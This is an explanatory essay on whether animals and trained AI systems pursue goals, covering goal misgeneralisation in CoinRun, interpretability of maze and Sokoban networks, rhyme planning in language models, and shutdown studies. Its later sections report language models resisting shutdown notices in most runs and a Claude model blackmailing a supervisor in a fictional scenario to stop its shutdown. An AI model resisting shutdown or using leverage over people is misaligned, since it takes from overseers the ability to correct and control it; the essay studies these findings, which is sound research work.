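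A hungry rat will eat food that is in front of it, so hunger could already affect its behaviour. The rat also knew that the lever brought pellets, but it didn't know that these pellets were especially good when it was hungry. Neither a command to eat nor a description of low energy supplies that information. To press the lever in order to relieve its hunger, the rat has to connect being hungry with the value of the pellets.

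Psychologists have disagreed about whether people also have to learn what their sensations urge them to do. Kononova mentions Hilde Bruch, who treated eating disorders and thought they arose when people had not properly learned to match bodily sensations with the motivation to eat. Breathing is different, because babies do it without lessons, but other ways of relieving air hunger probably have to be learned. A child with asthma has to find out what an inhaler does for her before she can want it when she is short of breath.

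This lets us separate the instinctive and intentional parts of an escape. The same air hunger may lead the swimmer to gasp at the surface or to swim towards a friend's spare mouthpiece. The gasp may be an instinctive response to her condition, but swimming to the mouthpiece is intentional because it depends on what she has learned about where air comes from and on her wanting it now.

### A robot that never sees its battery

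A hypothetical example shows how the same question arises for a trained machine. Engineers train a robot to move around a building with hot and cool rooms, where only the cool rooms have chargers in the floor. The training program subtracts 10 points whenever the battery is low, but the robot has no battery gauge. Its network receives only the temperature of the room and the position of the door.

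Suppose that during training, the battery is low nine times out of ten when the robot stays in a hot room, and one time out of ten when it moves to a cool one. The robot loses an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9 points by staying and 0.1 × 10 = 1 point by leaving. Training therefore strengthens its tendency to leave hot rooms. Anyone who knew about the punishment might say that the robot was escaping a low battery.

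The engineers then freeze the weights and set the temperature and the battery level separately.

| Room | Battery | What the robot does | Would training have punished it at this battery level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Low | Leaves | Yes |
| Hot | Full | Leaves | No |
| Cool | Low | Stays | Yes |
| Cool | Full | Stays | No |

The robot responds to temperature, even though its punishment depended on the battery. In a cool room without a charger, it would stay until its battery ran out. It needed charge all along, but nothing in it was sensitive to that need when temperature no longer correlated with charge.

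If goals are patterns in behaviour, the robot was escaping hot rooms, because that predicts what it does in all four cases. A theory based on learning can imply instead that it was escaping a low battery. The network's response to heat came to control the robot's movements because heat accompanied a low battery in training, so on Dretske's approach the response may represent a low battery. The robot would then be making a mistake, like the bird that pecked at a red bead, when it leaves a hot room with a full battery. As with the robot vacuum, though, this interpretation is a poor guide to where the robot will go next.

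If goals are internal states, even "it was escaping heat" may attribute too much to the robot. Its network might contain only a rule that makes it leave when the temperature is high. The engineers could test this with a robot that had learned elsewhere that a wall switch cools a room. If it pressed the switch and stayed, that would be some evidence that it wanted to be cool and had more than one way to become cool. Pressing the switch might be another fixed response, though, so the engineers would also need to vary what the switch did. If the robot drove out past the switch every time, the simple rule would explain its behaviour as well as a goal would.

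Carbon dioxide resembles the temperature in this example, and oxygen resembles the battery. Ordinarily, breathing too little raises carbon dioxide and lowers oxygen, so a creature that responds mainly to carbon dioxide also avoids running short of oxygen. The comparison isn't exact, because the body also has oxygen sensors. A closer match would be a robot with a sensitive thermometer and a battery gauge that had less influence on the robot's behaviour.

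A missing sensor doesn't prove that a system lacks a representation either. If the battery lasted about 100 steps, a network with some memory could count its steps since it last charged and go to a charger after 80, whatever the temperature. That count would stand for the battery level and guide the robot's behaviour. It could also be wrong, such as when an old battery drained faster than usual. But in the original building, leaving hot rooms already avoids most of the punishment, so training might never produce such a count.

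We also can't assume that the robot leaves hot rooms in order to avoid punishment, because its network never received the punishment as an input. It is similarly unclear whether language-model agents that resist being shut down are avoiding the shutdown itself or only an unfinished task.

### Describing and valuing together

The puzzle about breathing assumes that the swimmer first represents her situation and then judges it to be bad. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) questions this order. In most reinforcement learning, an engineer separately chooses how to describe the possible states of the world and how much reward each one earns. The paper proposes that in animals and people, the description and the evaluation develop together from a goal.

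They draw on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who thought that we group things because they serve the same purpose. A thirsty person may treat several different objects as cups because each would let her drink. On Dharmakīrti's view, the objects have nothing else in common that makes them cups.

To make this precise, Amir and colleagues define an experience as a series of actions and observations. A policy makes some experiences more likely than others, and a goal ranks the resulting sets of probabilities from better to worse. If P_π stands for the probabilities that policy π gives to each possible experience, two policies fall into the same group when

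P_π ∼ P_π′

where ∼ means that the goal ranks them equally. Amir and colleagues call each such group a telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

For example, someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat every route that gets there as the same. If she also wants coffee, she has to distinguish the routes that pass her favourite café from those that don't. Her new goal changes which differences matter, even though her surroundings are the same. Similarly, a hungry rat in a maze can ignore the difference between two ways of behaving if they are equally likely to lead to food. If it becomes thirsty, it may need to distinguish them.

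On this view, the swimmer can want to change her blood without first having a neutral description of it. She only has to distinguish courses of action that get her air from those that don't, and in doing so she already treats one kind as better. Millikan's idea is similar, but it concerns what a single signal means rather than how a creature groups its possible experiences.

The approach also helps identify what the battery robot was escaping. If the battery is full and will stay full, a hot room and a cool room are equally good for avoiding a low battery. Yet the robot treats them differently, and it treats a cool room the same whether its battery is full or nearly empty. It makes the distinctions that matter for avoiding heat.

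Balleine's results with rats make it harder to accept that describing and valuing are one process. The rats could learn how to get the pellets before they learned what the pellets were worth when they were hungry, so the two kinds of learning can happen at different times. Amir and colleagues could say that the rats' goal is whatever they currently prefer, and that hunger changes this preference only after the rats have eaten the pellets while hungry. The theory would then need to explain why that experience is necessary.

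Amir and colleagues also keep some description separate from the goal. To work out which experiences a policy makes likely, an agent needs a model of how its surroundings respond, and they assume that this model stays fixed. The woman walking to the park must already know which streets lead past the café, whether or not she wants coffee today. The planning robot in the earlier example used this kind of knowledge when the door lost its value. A creature that had only the groupings produced by its current goal would have to relearn its way around each time it wanted something else.

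## What experiments on trained networks show

Unlike the invented robots in the earlier examples, a real network has inner workings that researchers must discover. They want to know whether the network represents an outcome and acts because of that representation, or has only a trained response that usually produces the outcome. To find out, they can change the network's surroundings, read its internal activity with probes, or edit that activity and watch what the network does next.

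### Running past the coin

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play it from the screen's pixels and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained networks still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

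This is the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in new surroundings keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. The engineers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But in every training level, running to the right earned the same reward as going to the coin, so training favoured neither.

How often such an agent gets the coin can be a misleading sign of whether it is pursuing coins, because it runs into many of them by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the difference might come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

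More varied training largely removes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made a large difference. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to produce an agent that collected coins anywhere. So networks like these can learn to go to the coin, and the original ones didn't because their training never required it.

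It is harder to say what the original agent was pursuing. It might have been heading for the end of the level, or for the tall wall where the coin used to be. To find out, the researchers let the character pass through the wall. In all 114 runs in which it got that far, it went through and kept moving right, which rules out the wall as its target. This result also makes "keep moving right" a better description than "reach the end", and moving right is a direction rather than an outcome. A rule such as "go right, and jump when something is in the way" might account for most of what the agent did without the agent representing anything ahead of it. But a network that represented the far end as a place to reach would have behaved the same way in ordinary levels, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

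The network had a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training program uses this estimate to judge whether a move went better or worse than expected. On 950 images from the game, the estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no detectable difference to it. The estimate peaked just before the wall, but the character ran straight on through. Someone who had taken the critic for the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop there. The critic influences the weights during training, but the policy doesn't use it to choose moves.

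Langosco and colleagues use Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices to define goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid, the comparison gave a policy that always went to the square where its goal used to be a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was only 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. A high probability shows only that the behaviour is better described as seeking something, which is the pattern view's standard for having a goal.

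In another of their games, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests. It was rewarded only for opening chests, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was already carrying. The pictures would attract an agent that approached anything that looked like a key, much as Dretske's bird pecks at a red bead, but an agent that wanted keys in order to open chests would have no reason to approach them.

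### Moving the cheese inside a network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internal workings of another of these networks, which steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the maze's top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

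Researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of the distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which still helped to predict the mouse's choice after the researchers accounted for the number of steps it would have to take. An agent comparing the lengths of two routes would not use the straight-line distance, so the mouse seems more likely to be drawn in by the sight of nearby cheese.

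A layer about halfway through the network has 128 small grids of numbers, each laid out roughly like the maze. In 11 of them, the high values moved with the cheese. To see whether the network used these 11 grids, the researchers ran it on one maze but replaced the numbers in the grids with numbers recorded in another maze. The swap changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places.

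The researchers also set just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value by hand, which often sent the mouse past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese was more effective than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

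The 11 grids therefore represent where the cheese is, rather than merely carrying information about it. Mini and colleagues call them goal representations. But an edit that changes the cheese's location in these grids may leave the mouse's interest in cheese unchanged. In that case, the edit would change what Davidson calls a belief, rather than a desire.

Another of their edits comes closer to changing a desire. They recorded the network's activity with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity while it was running. The mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese. But the effect was often the same as if the network couldn't see the cheese, so this edit may also have removed a belief. Adding the difference, which ought to strengthen a desire, had no effect. In a similar edit for the top-right corner, adding the difference attracted the mouse to the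 corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. If the network had one internal setting for how much it wanted each place, we would expect to be able to both raise and lower it.

### Plans in a puzzle-playing network

Mazes like these don't require much foresight. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at FAR.AI, pointed out on the podcast AXRP that the mouse can go up and right, and correct its course if it goes somewhat wrong. That approach fails in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box back, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

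Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error. "Model-free" means that engineers gave the network neither a model of the game nor a procedure for searching ahead. The trained network might still work out consequences when it chooses a move. The researchers counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their results, and acted on them.

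The researchers trained probes to read two predictions from the network's activity for each square of the board: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both depend on what the network will do, so they aren't visible on the board. Because a probe might still work them out itself, the researchers kept the probes very small, with 160 adjustable numbers each, and trained other probes on the board alone for comparison. The probes that read the network's activity did far better.

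The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. As the network computes, several paths grow at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes a longer path replaces a short one that wouldn't work. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, giving the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded paths predicted the network's later actions more accurately. Much of this evidence consists of individual examples, so the claim that the network evaluates its plans is less well supported than the claim that it has them.

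To test whether the plans guide the network's moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they edited the network's activity to mark the short route as one it would never use. They also marked the start of the long route with the direction to take, until the network moved that way. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of a similar size using probes with random settings.

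| Layer they edited | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between probes, but the trained probes did better at every layer. The edit specified only the start of the long route, and the network filled in the rest and still got every box onto a target. That would be hard to explain if the network's activity were only a record of the moves it was about to make.

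Model-free training gave the robot a stored value of 9 for picking up the key, but it can also produce something like search if the network has enough capacity and the task requires looking ahead. Of the networks considered so far, this one is the strongest candidate for representing outcomes and acting on them. However, the edits changed its route but not its destination, so they don't show which internal state, if any, makes the targets worth reaching.

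Garriga-Alonso's team trained a similar network, with 1.29 million weights. He reports that they too could read its plans many steps ahead, and could write in new plans that the network carried out. This is not a fully independent replication, since he also co-wrote the Cambridge study. His team also noticed that the network often paced at the start of a level without pushing anything. When they gave it extra computation while it stood still, the pacing that would have followed disappeared. Pacing gave the network time that it needed, but, as with the woodlouse in dry air, it doesn't follow that anything in the network represented the need. He also thinks that trained networks may well contain simpler tendencies, such as a tendency to go right, alongside their plans.

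### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Language models write one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Anthropic's researchers had guessed that their model Claude did this without much forethought when writing rhymes, such as a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it" and whose second ends with "starving rabbit".

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. They broke the model's activity into features, many of which people can label. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although this didn't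 rhyme. Swapping one word for another changed the ending only when they did it at the line break.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which stress-tests the experiment on much smaller open models, contrasts planning with pure improvisation, in which a model chooses the rhyme only when it has to write it. Improvisation could explain why a line ends in a rhyme, but it can't easily explain why an edit at the line break would change the ending several words later, or why the words in between would change to suit the new ending.

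Other researchers have looked for planning in models that anyone can download. *What’s the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 such models, from 1,050 lines of verse and 500 questions. For example, to answer one of the questions with "elephant", a model has to write "an" first, so its choice of article can show whether it has already selected the noun.

Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the words leading up to it. In Qwen-3 models, this ability grew with size. Models that planned had features for an upcoming word such as "accountant", and these features caused them to write "an" instead of "a". A closely related paper, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, reports that removing such features changes the output. With couplets, the models often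 identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

These results complicate Butlin's argument that a model trained only to predict text hasn't learned to choose words for what they make possible later. People who write couplets often have the rhyme in mind before they finish the line, so a model that anticipates the ending can predict their lines better. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after learning to predict text, and the experiment doesn't show which stage produced the planning. Butlin could also reply that he was asking why a model came to write as it does, whereas the features explain how it writes.

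A planned rhyme is a represented outcome that guides action, but it lasts for only about a line, and these experiments show no sign that the model would put much effort into achieving it.

### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* covers a longer task, in which a model has to reach a goal square. The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with layouts ranging from no walls to a full maze. The model received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing, and then chose one step at a time.

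The model kept to a best route in 97.3% of its steps on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It made no wrong steps on grids without walls, but only 66.6% of its steps were right in full mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is some evidence that the model wasn't relying on a habit like the mouse's preference for the top-right corner.

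Keys had more effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong steps went towards it. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The goal in the prompt mostly determines what the agent does, but this association still has some influence, as it did to a much greater degree in the agent that collected keys it couldn't use.

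They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. On 11-by-11 grids, a simple linear probe labelled 39.1% of the squares correctly and a more flexible one 75.7%. The flexible probe's maps usually marked the true goal square as a goal, but they also marked its neighbours and showed the walls unclearly. The best single guess at the position of the agent or the goal was off by less than two squares on average.

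A step that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the grid as the model represents it, just as someone with a bad map may purposefully take a wrong turning. Behaviour alone can't show whether this has happened, so the researchers checked the agent's wrong steps against the decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of them were right according to the decoded map, with 37.4% in full mazes and 88.4% in nearly open grids. The researchers conclude that many of the failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

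That reading is reasonable, but the figure needs careful interpretation. In an open grid, two of the four possible steps often lie on a best route, so a map that puts the goal slightly out of place will make some wrong steps look right by chance. The real grid also predicted the agent's steps better overall than the decoded map did (about 87% against 82.5%), which we would not expect if the map accurately captured what the model was acting on. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal made the maps fit better than the real grid, but it also gave each step more ways to count as correct.

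Another probe predicted the next ten steps at once from the model's activity. It got the first step right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. For stretches of five steps or more, the probe did better with activity from before the reasoning, but even then it got all of the first five steps right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, which is a weak baseline because routes often run straight for several squares. The accuracy with which the map could be read fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. Reasoning may turn a rough picture of the whole grid into a decision about the next step. By that point the model can also reread what it has written, so its activity may not have to hold as much of the route.

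### What a probe leaves open and what an edit adds

The researchers found it much harder to show that the model used the map. They replaced the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the step the model chose only if they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing the activity in one layer, at the kind of position where they had read the map, had no effect. They regard the causal link between the map and the model's choices as an open problem.

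Like any probe, this one may have read information that the network does not use. The flexible probe also did much better than the linear one, so it may have assembled a map from scattered clues that the model itself never combined.

Edits can help show whether a network uses a piece of information, because changing information it ignores should not change what it does. But an edit may fail because the network keeps the same information somewhere else, as the maze network seems to. An edit may also change behaviour without changing a goal. For example, making "left" more likely at every step would send the mouse left without showing what it was after. The edits to the Sokoban network and to Claude are better evidence because the researchers changed one part of a plan, and the network adjusted other parts to fit.

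### Separating effort from ability

A system may also do badly because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, treat goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards the goal in its instructions. Their score is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

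R_actual is the model's average result, and R_random is the average result of acting at random. R_capable is the result the model would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. The researchers estimate R_capable by testing the model on each part of the task separately, then simulating how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it did in those tests.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average. A model that could build one of 18 centimetres builds one of 17, so its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A less capable model that could build only as high as 17 centimetres would score 1 for the same tower. MacDermott and colleagues' predictive measure doesn't account for this difference in ability.

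The blocks in the experiments were between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block any number of times, and each measurement had a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. The models took several measurements when measuring was the whole task, but every model took significantly fewer when it was a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

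Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their capabilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when it also had to work out which tower to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and mostly also in a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. All eight are now well behind current models, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

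A model may have a goal despite a low score, because its training may also have favoured short answers or quick completion, which would compete with careful measurement. The researchers note that people and animals also balance an explicit goal against background ones, such as saving energy. Persistence can be mistaken for pursuit of a goal, since weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and kept repeating a measurement. A model with only a trained response could also get a full score, just as a thermostat uses every capability it has.

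### What a devaluation test would require

Everitt and colleagues also varied how much the task seemed to matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. The second instruction is a crude way of lowering the value of an outcome. Careless work may simply be a likely continuation of a text about not bothering, whether or not the model's behaviour depends on what the task is worth. Psychologists' devaluation tests avoid this problem by changing the value of one outcome separately from the action that produces it, then testing the action without new feedback.

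The CoinRun and maze networks take in only the screen, so once their weights are frozen, they have no way to register that coins or cheese have become bad. Researchers would have to train them a little further. Suppose a network has learned to steer a mouse through a maze where the left corridor leads to cheese and the right one to grapes, both equally rewarded and hidden behind doors. In a separate room, the researchers punish the network when the mouse steps onto cheese and reward it when the mouse steps onto grapes. They then freeze the weights and return the mouse to the fork, with no food behind either door.

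A mouse that chooses a corridor because of what is at the end should now go right from the first trial, whereas one with a stored response to the fork should go left as often as before. The doors are needed to hide the cheese from the fork. The extra training might teach the network to turn away from the sight of cheese, and if it could see the cheese from the fork, that response alone would send it right. To check whether further training disturbs old habits in general, a second network should receive just as much punishment in the separate room for something unrelated to cheese. As with the rats, the researchers would also have to check that the first mouse has learned the cheese's new value.

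In the grid, removing the door cut the share of runs in which the agent picked up the key from 100% to 17%, with no punishment or further training, so the agent seems to have fetched the key mostly for its use. This comes close to a test of the agent's goal, but it changes only the value of a means. With a language model, a change in the text can test the goal itself. Suppose a user asks the agent to take a parcel to a certain square because a colleague is waiting there, and a later message mentions that she has moved to another square. If the agent changes course without a new instruction, it is responding to the purpose of the delivery. Varying the wording and the reason for the change would make it less likely that the agent was only reacting to a familiar kind of message.

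## How to read language-model agents that seem to want something

When a language model keeps working after a notice that it is about to be switched off, it may have a survival instinct, as people readily assume, or it may only want to finish its job, which it can't do once it is off. It may also want neither. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by changing what the model reads.

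### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported the best-known experiments in 2025 and a further study in 2026. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the later study, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems to fetch and solve. Partway through, the model received a notice that fetching the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

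Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. The results were less predictable when the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown. GPT-5 then resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task only reduced the figure to 67%. It fell to 2% when the researchers wrote that this instruction took priority over all others.

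Thorstad warns against reading much into these numbers. The study used a single task in which the models could do no serious harm, and most of the resistance that remained after the extra instruction came from one model. These are good reasons not to generalise, but they don't explain why the models kept going.

### Which instruction comes first

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for the cause. They built a similar environment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to collect problems one by one and hand in all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that requesting another would shut the machine down, so a model that obeyed could not hand in its answers.

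They counted Gemini as complying only if it requested the next problem at once. Each figure below comes from 1,000 runs.

| What the researchers told Gemini | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown notice might appear, and it should comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, and requesting the next problem is how to comply | 100% |
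| The same, and a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| Nothing beforehand, and the notice came only after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each.

In the 93% of runs in the first row where Gemini didn't comply, it often tried to hand in its answers early or save its results rather than sabotage the shutdown. When it had advance warning and still didn't comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the main task or at least not losing its progress. It also wondered whether the notice was part of the challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning and in 89% of the smaller number with one.

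The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. They didn't claim their wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well in their own environment. Palisade's researchers don't believe a general survival drive explains the behaviour either. They attribute much of it to something like a drive to complete tasks.

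### What a change of wording can show

The new wording resembles the outcome-devaluation tests that psychologists use on rats, but it is less strict. In those tests, a rat has to work out that the lever is no longer worth pressing. The clearest instruction to Gemini named the step it should take, so a system that followed the most explicit instruction in the text would pass whether or not it cared about the maths problems.

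The result rules out a response like the goose's, which runs to its end once triggered. For these models in this setting, it also rules out a wish to survive that is strong enough to override a clear order.

Sending the notice after Gemini had handed in its answers comes closer to an animal test, because staying on could no longer help with the task. An agent that wanted to stay on as an end in itself would have had as much reason to resist as before. But the late notice also removed the conflict between two instructions, so the result can't show whether Gemini had been staying on to finish the task or had only been unsure which instruction to follow.

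A small calculation shows why sensitivity to wording is compatible with having a goal. Suppose an agent gains 10 by handing in its answers and loses 30 by defying a shutdown order that really does come first. Let q be the probability it gives to the order's coming first, and suppose that resisting always works. Complying is worth 0, and resisting is worth

10 − 30q

At q = 0.1, resisting is worth 7, so the agent resists. If clearer wording raises q to 0.9, resisting is worth −17, so it complies. Once the agent has handed in its answers, resisting gains it nothing and is worth −30q, so it has no reason to resist under any wording.

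Now suppose the agent also values staying on for its own sake, by an amount S. Under the clearest instruction, q is close to 1, so resisting is worth about S − 20, and the agent complies unless S is greater than 20. Perfect compliance therefore limits how much a model can value staying on compared with obeying, but it doesn't show that S is zero. The Google DeepMind researchers also accept that both sets of results are compatible with a mild preference for self-preservation.

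A commenter on Google DeepMind's post thought "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. The commenter believed the models recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them, but didn't consider this important enough to override explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing two tendencies: avoiding shutdown because it would stop the model from doing its current task, and self-preservation regardless of the task. The results fit the first, narrower tendency, and the researcher saw no need to assume the second.

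A model may have a general tendency to want to stay on, or it may work out afresh in every task that it should. This difference matters a lot to what the model's goal is, because only the general tendency would amount to wanting to survive. The reader thought the difference mattered little to the danger, since both kinds of model would behave much alike, and that may be right.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects from staying on will reliably try to prevent its shutdown. In his reply, Thorstad describes his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat it, but he prefers to let go once his owner has asked. His obedience doesn't show that he never wanted it. Similarly, an agent might prefer to carry on with its task and still prefer to stop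 once someone has asked it to.

### Three readings and what they predict

On the goal reading, the model represents an outcome, such as a finished task, and avoids shutdown in order to reach it. On the trained-response reading, training rewarded the model for getting past obstacles until the work was done, so it persists after a shutdown notice as it would after finding a file missing. The model need not represent what would be lost by stopping, much as gasping for air can keep a person alive without representing oxygen.

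On the role-play reading, the model plays a part it learned from human writing, in which threatened characters, including fictional computers, usually try to save themselves. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and his colleagues developed this idea in 2023. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to an accomplished actor. An actor whose character is willing to kneecap a rival may have no wish to do so himself, and his performance doesn't predict what he will do off stage.

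| What the researchers change | Goal reading | Trained-response reading | Role-play reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping clearly comes first | Complies, if it also wants to follow instructions | Complies, if training also taught it to obey such orders | Complies, if the part is an obedient assistant |
| Another system will finish the work | Stops resisting | Resists as before | Depends on the character |
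| A newer model will replace it | No change, if the task is unaffected | Little change | Resists more, if the part is a threatened machine |
| The same choice appears in a dull setting | No change | May change if familiar cues are missing | Resists less |

All three readings are consistent with a model complying when its instructions clearly put stopping first, so the wording experiments do little to distinguish them. Promising the model that another system will finish the work is more informative. This is a version of Ward and colleagues' test for intention, because it guarantees the outcome in advance. A model that resisted shutdown only to get the problems solved should stop resisting if it learns that another copy has already solved them. The message should not mention shutdown, or the model might again be following a hint about what to do.

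The threat of replacement did not change how Gemini, o3 or o4-mini behaved, which is some evidence against the idea that they were playing the part of a threatened machine. But the researchers added the threat only to the version with the clearest instructions. Adding it to the version in which Gemini complied 84% of the time would be a better test, because a tendency towards self-preservation might be enough to change Gemini's behaviour there.

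Another experiment fits the goal reading less well. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave its model Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues object that the scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. The scenario also had the plot of a thriller, so a model playing a role could have made the threat because it was the expected next step in the story.

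The researchers also tried a version in which they assigned no goal and the replacement system had the same aims as the model. Most of the models they tested still resorted to blackmail. Staying on no longer served any assigned task, so the blackmail looks more like role play or a wish to survive. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes, including bad reasoning and the models' distrust of the set-up. The right reading may differ between experiments, even with the same model.

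A system can also have goals while playing a role. An actor improvising a burglar looks for the safe, and if someone moves it, he looks elsewhere. During the scene, a represented outcome guides what he does. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation produces a separate agent, which would allow a language model to have goals in the same way. The role-play reading denies only that the goal would outlast the scene. That is only slightly reassuring if the model has working tools, because any files it deletes in character are actually deleted.

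### The apes that seemed to talk

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on "scheming" (an AI system's covert, strategic pursuit of aims its makers don't share) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Observers took this as a new phrase, but they didn't count how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense.

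The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, recorded all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's most famous sentence was sixteen signs of repeated demands for an orange. Nim might have learned only that he would get the orange if he kept signing.

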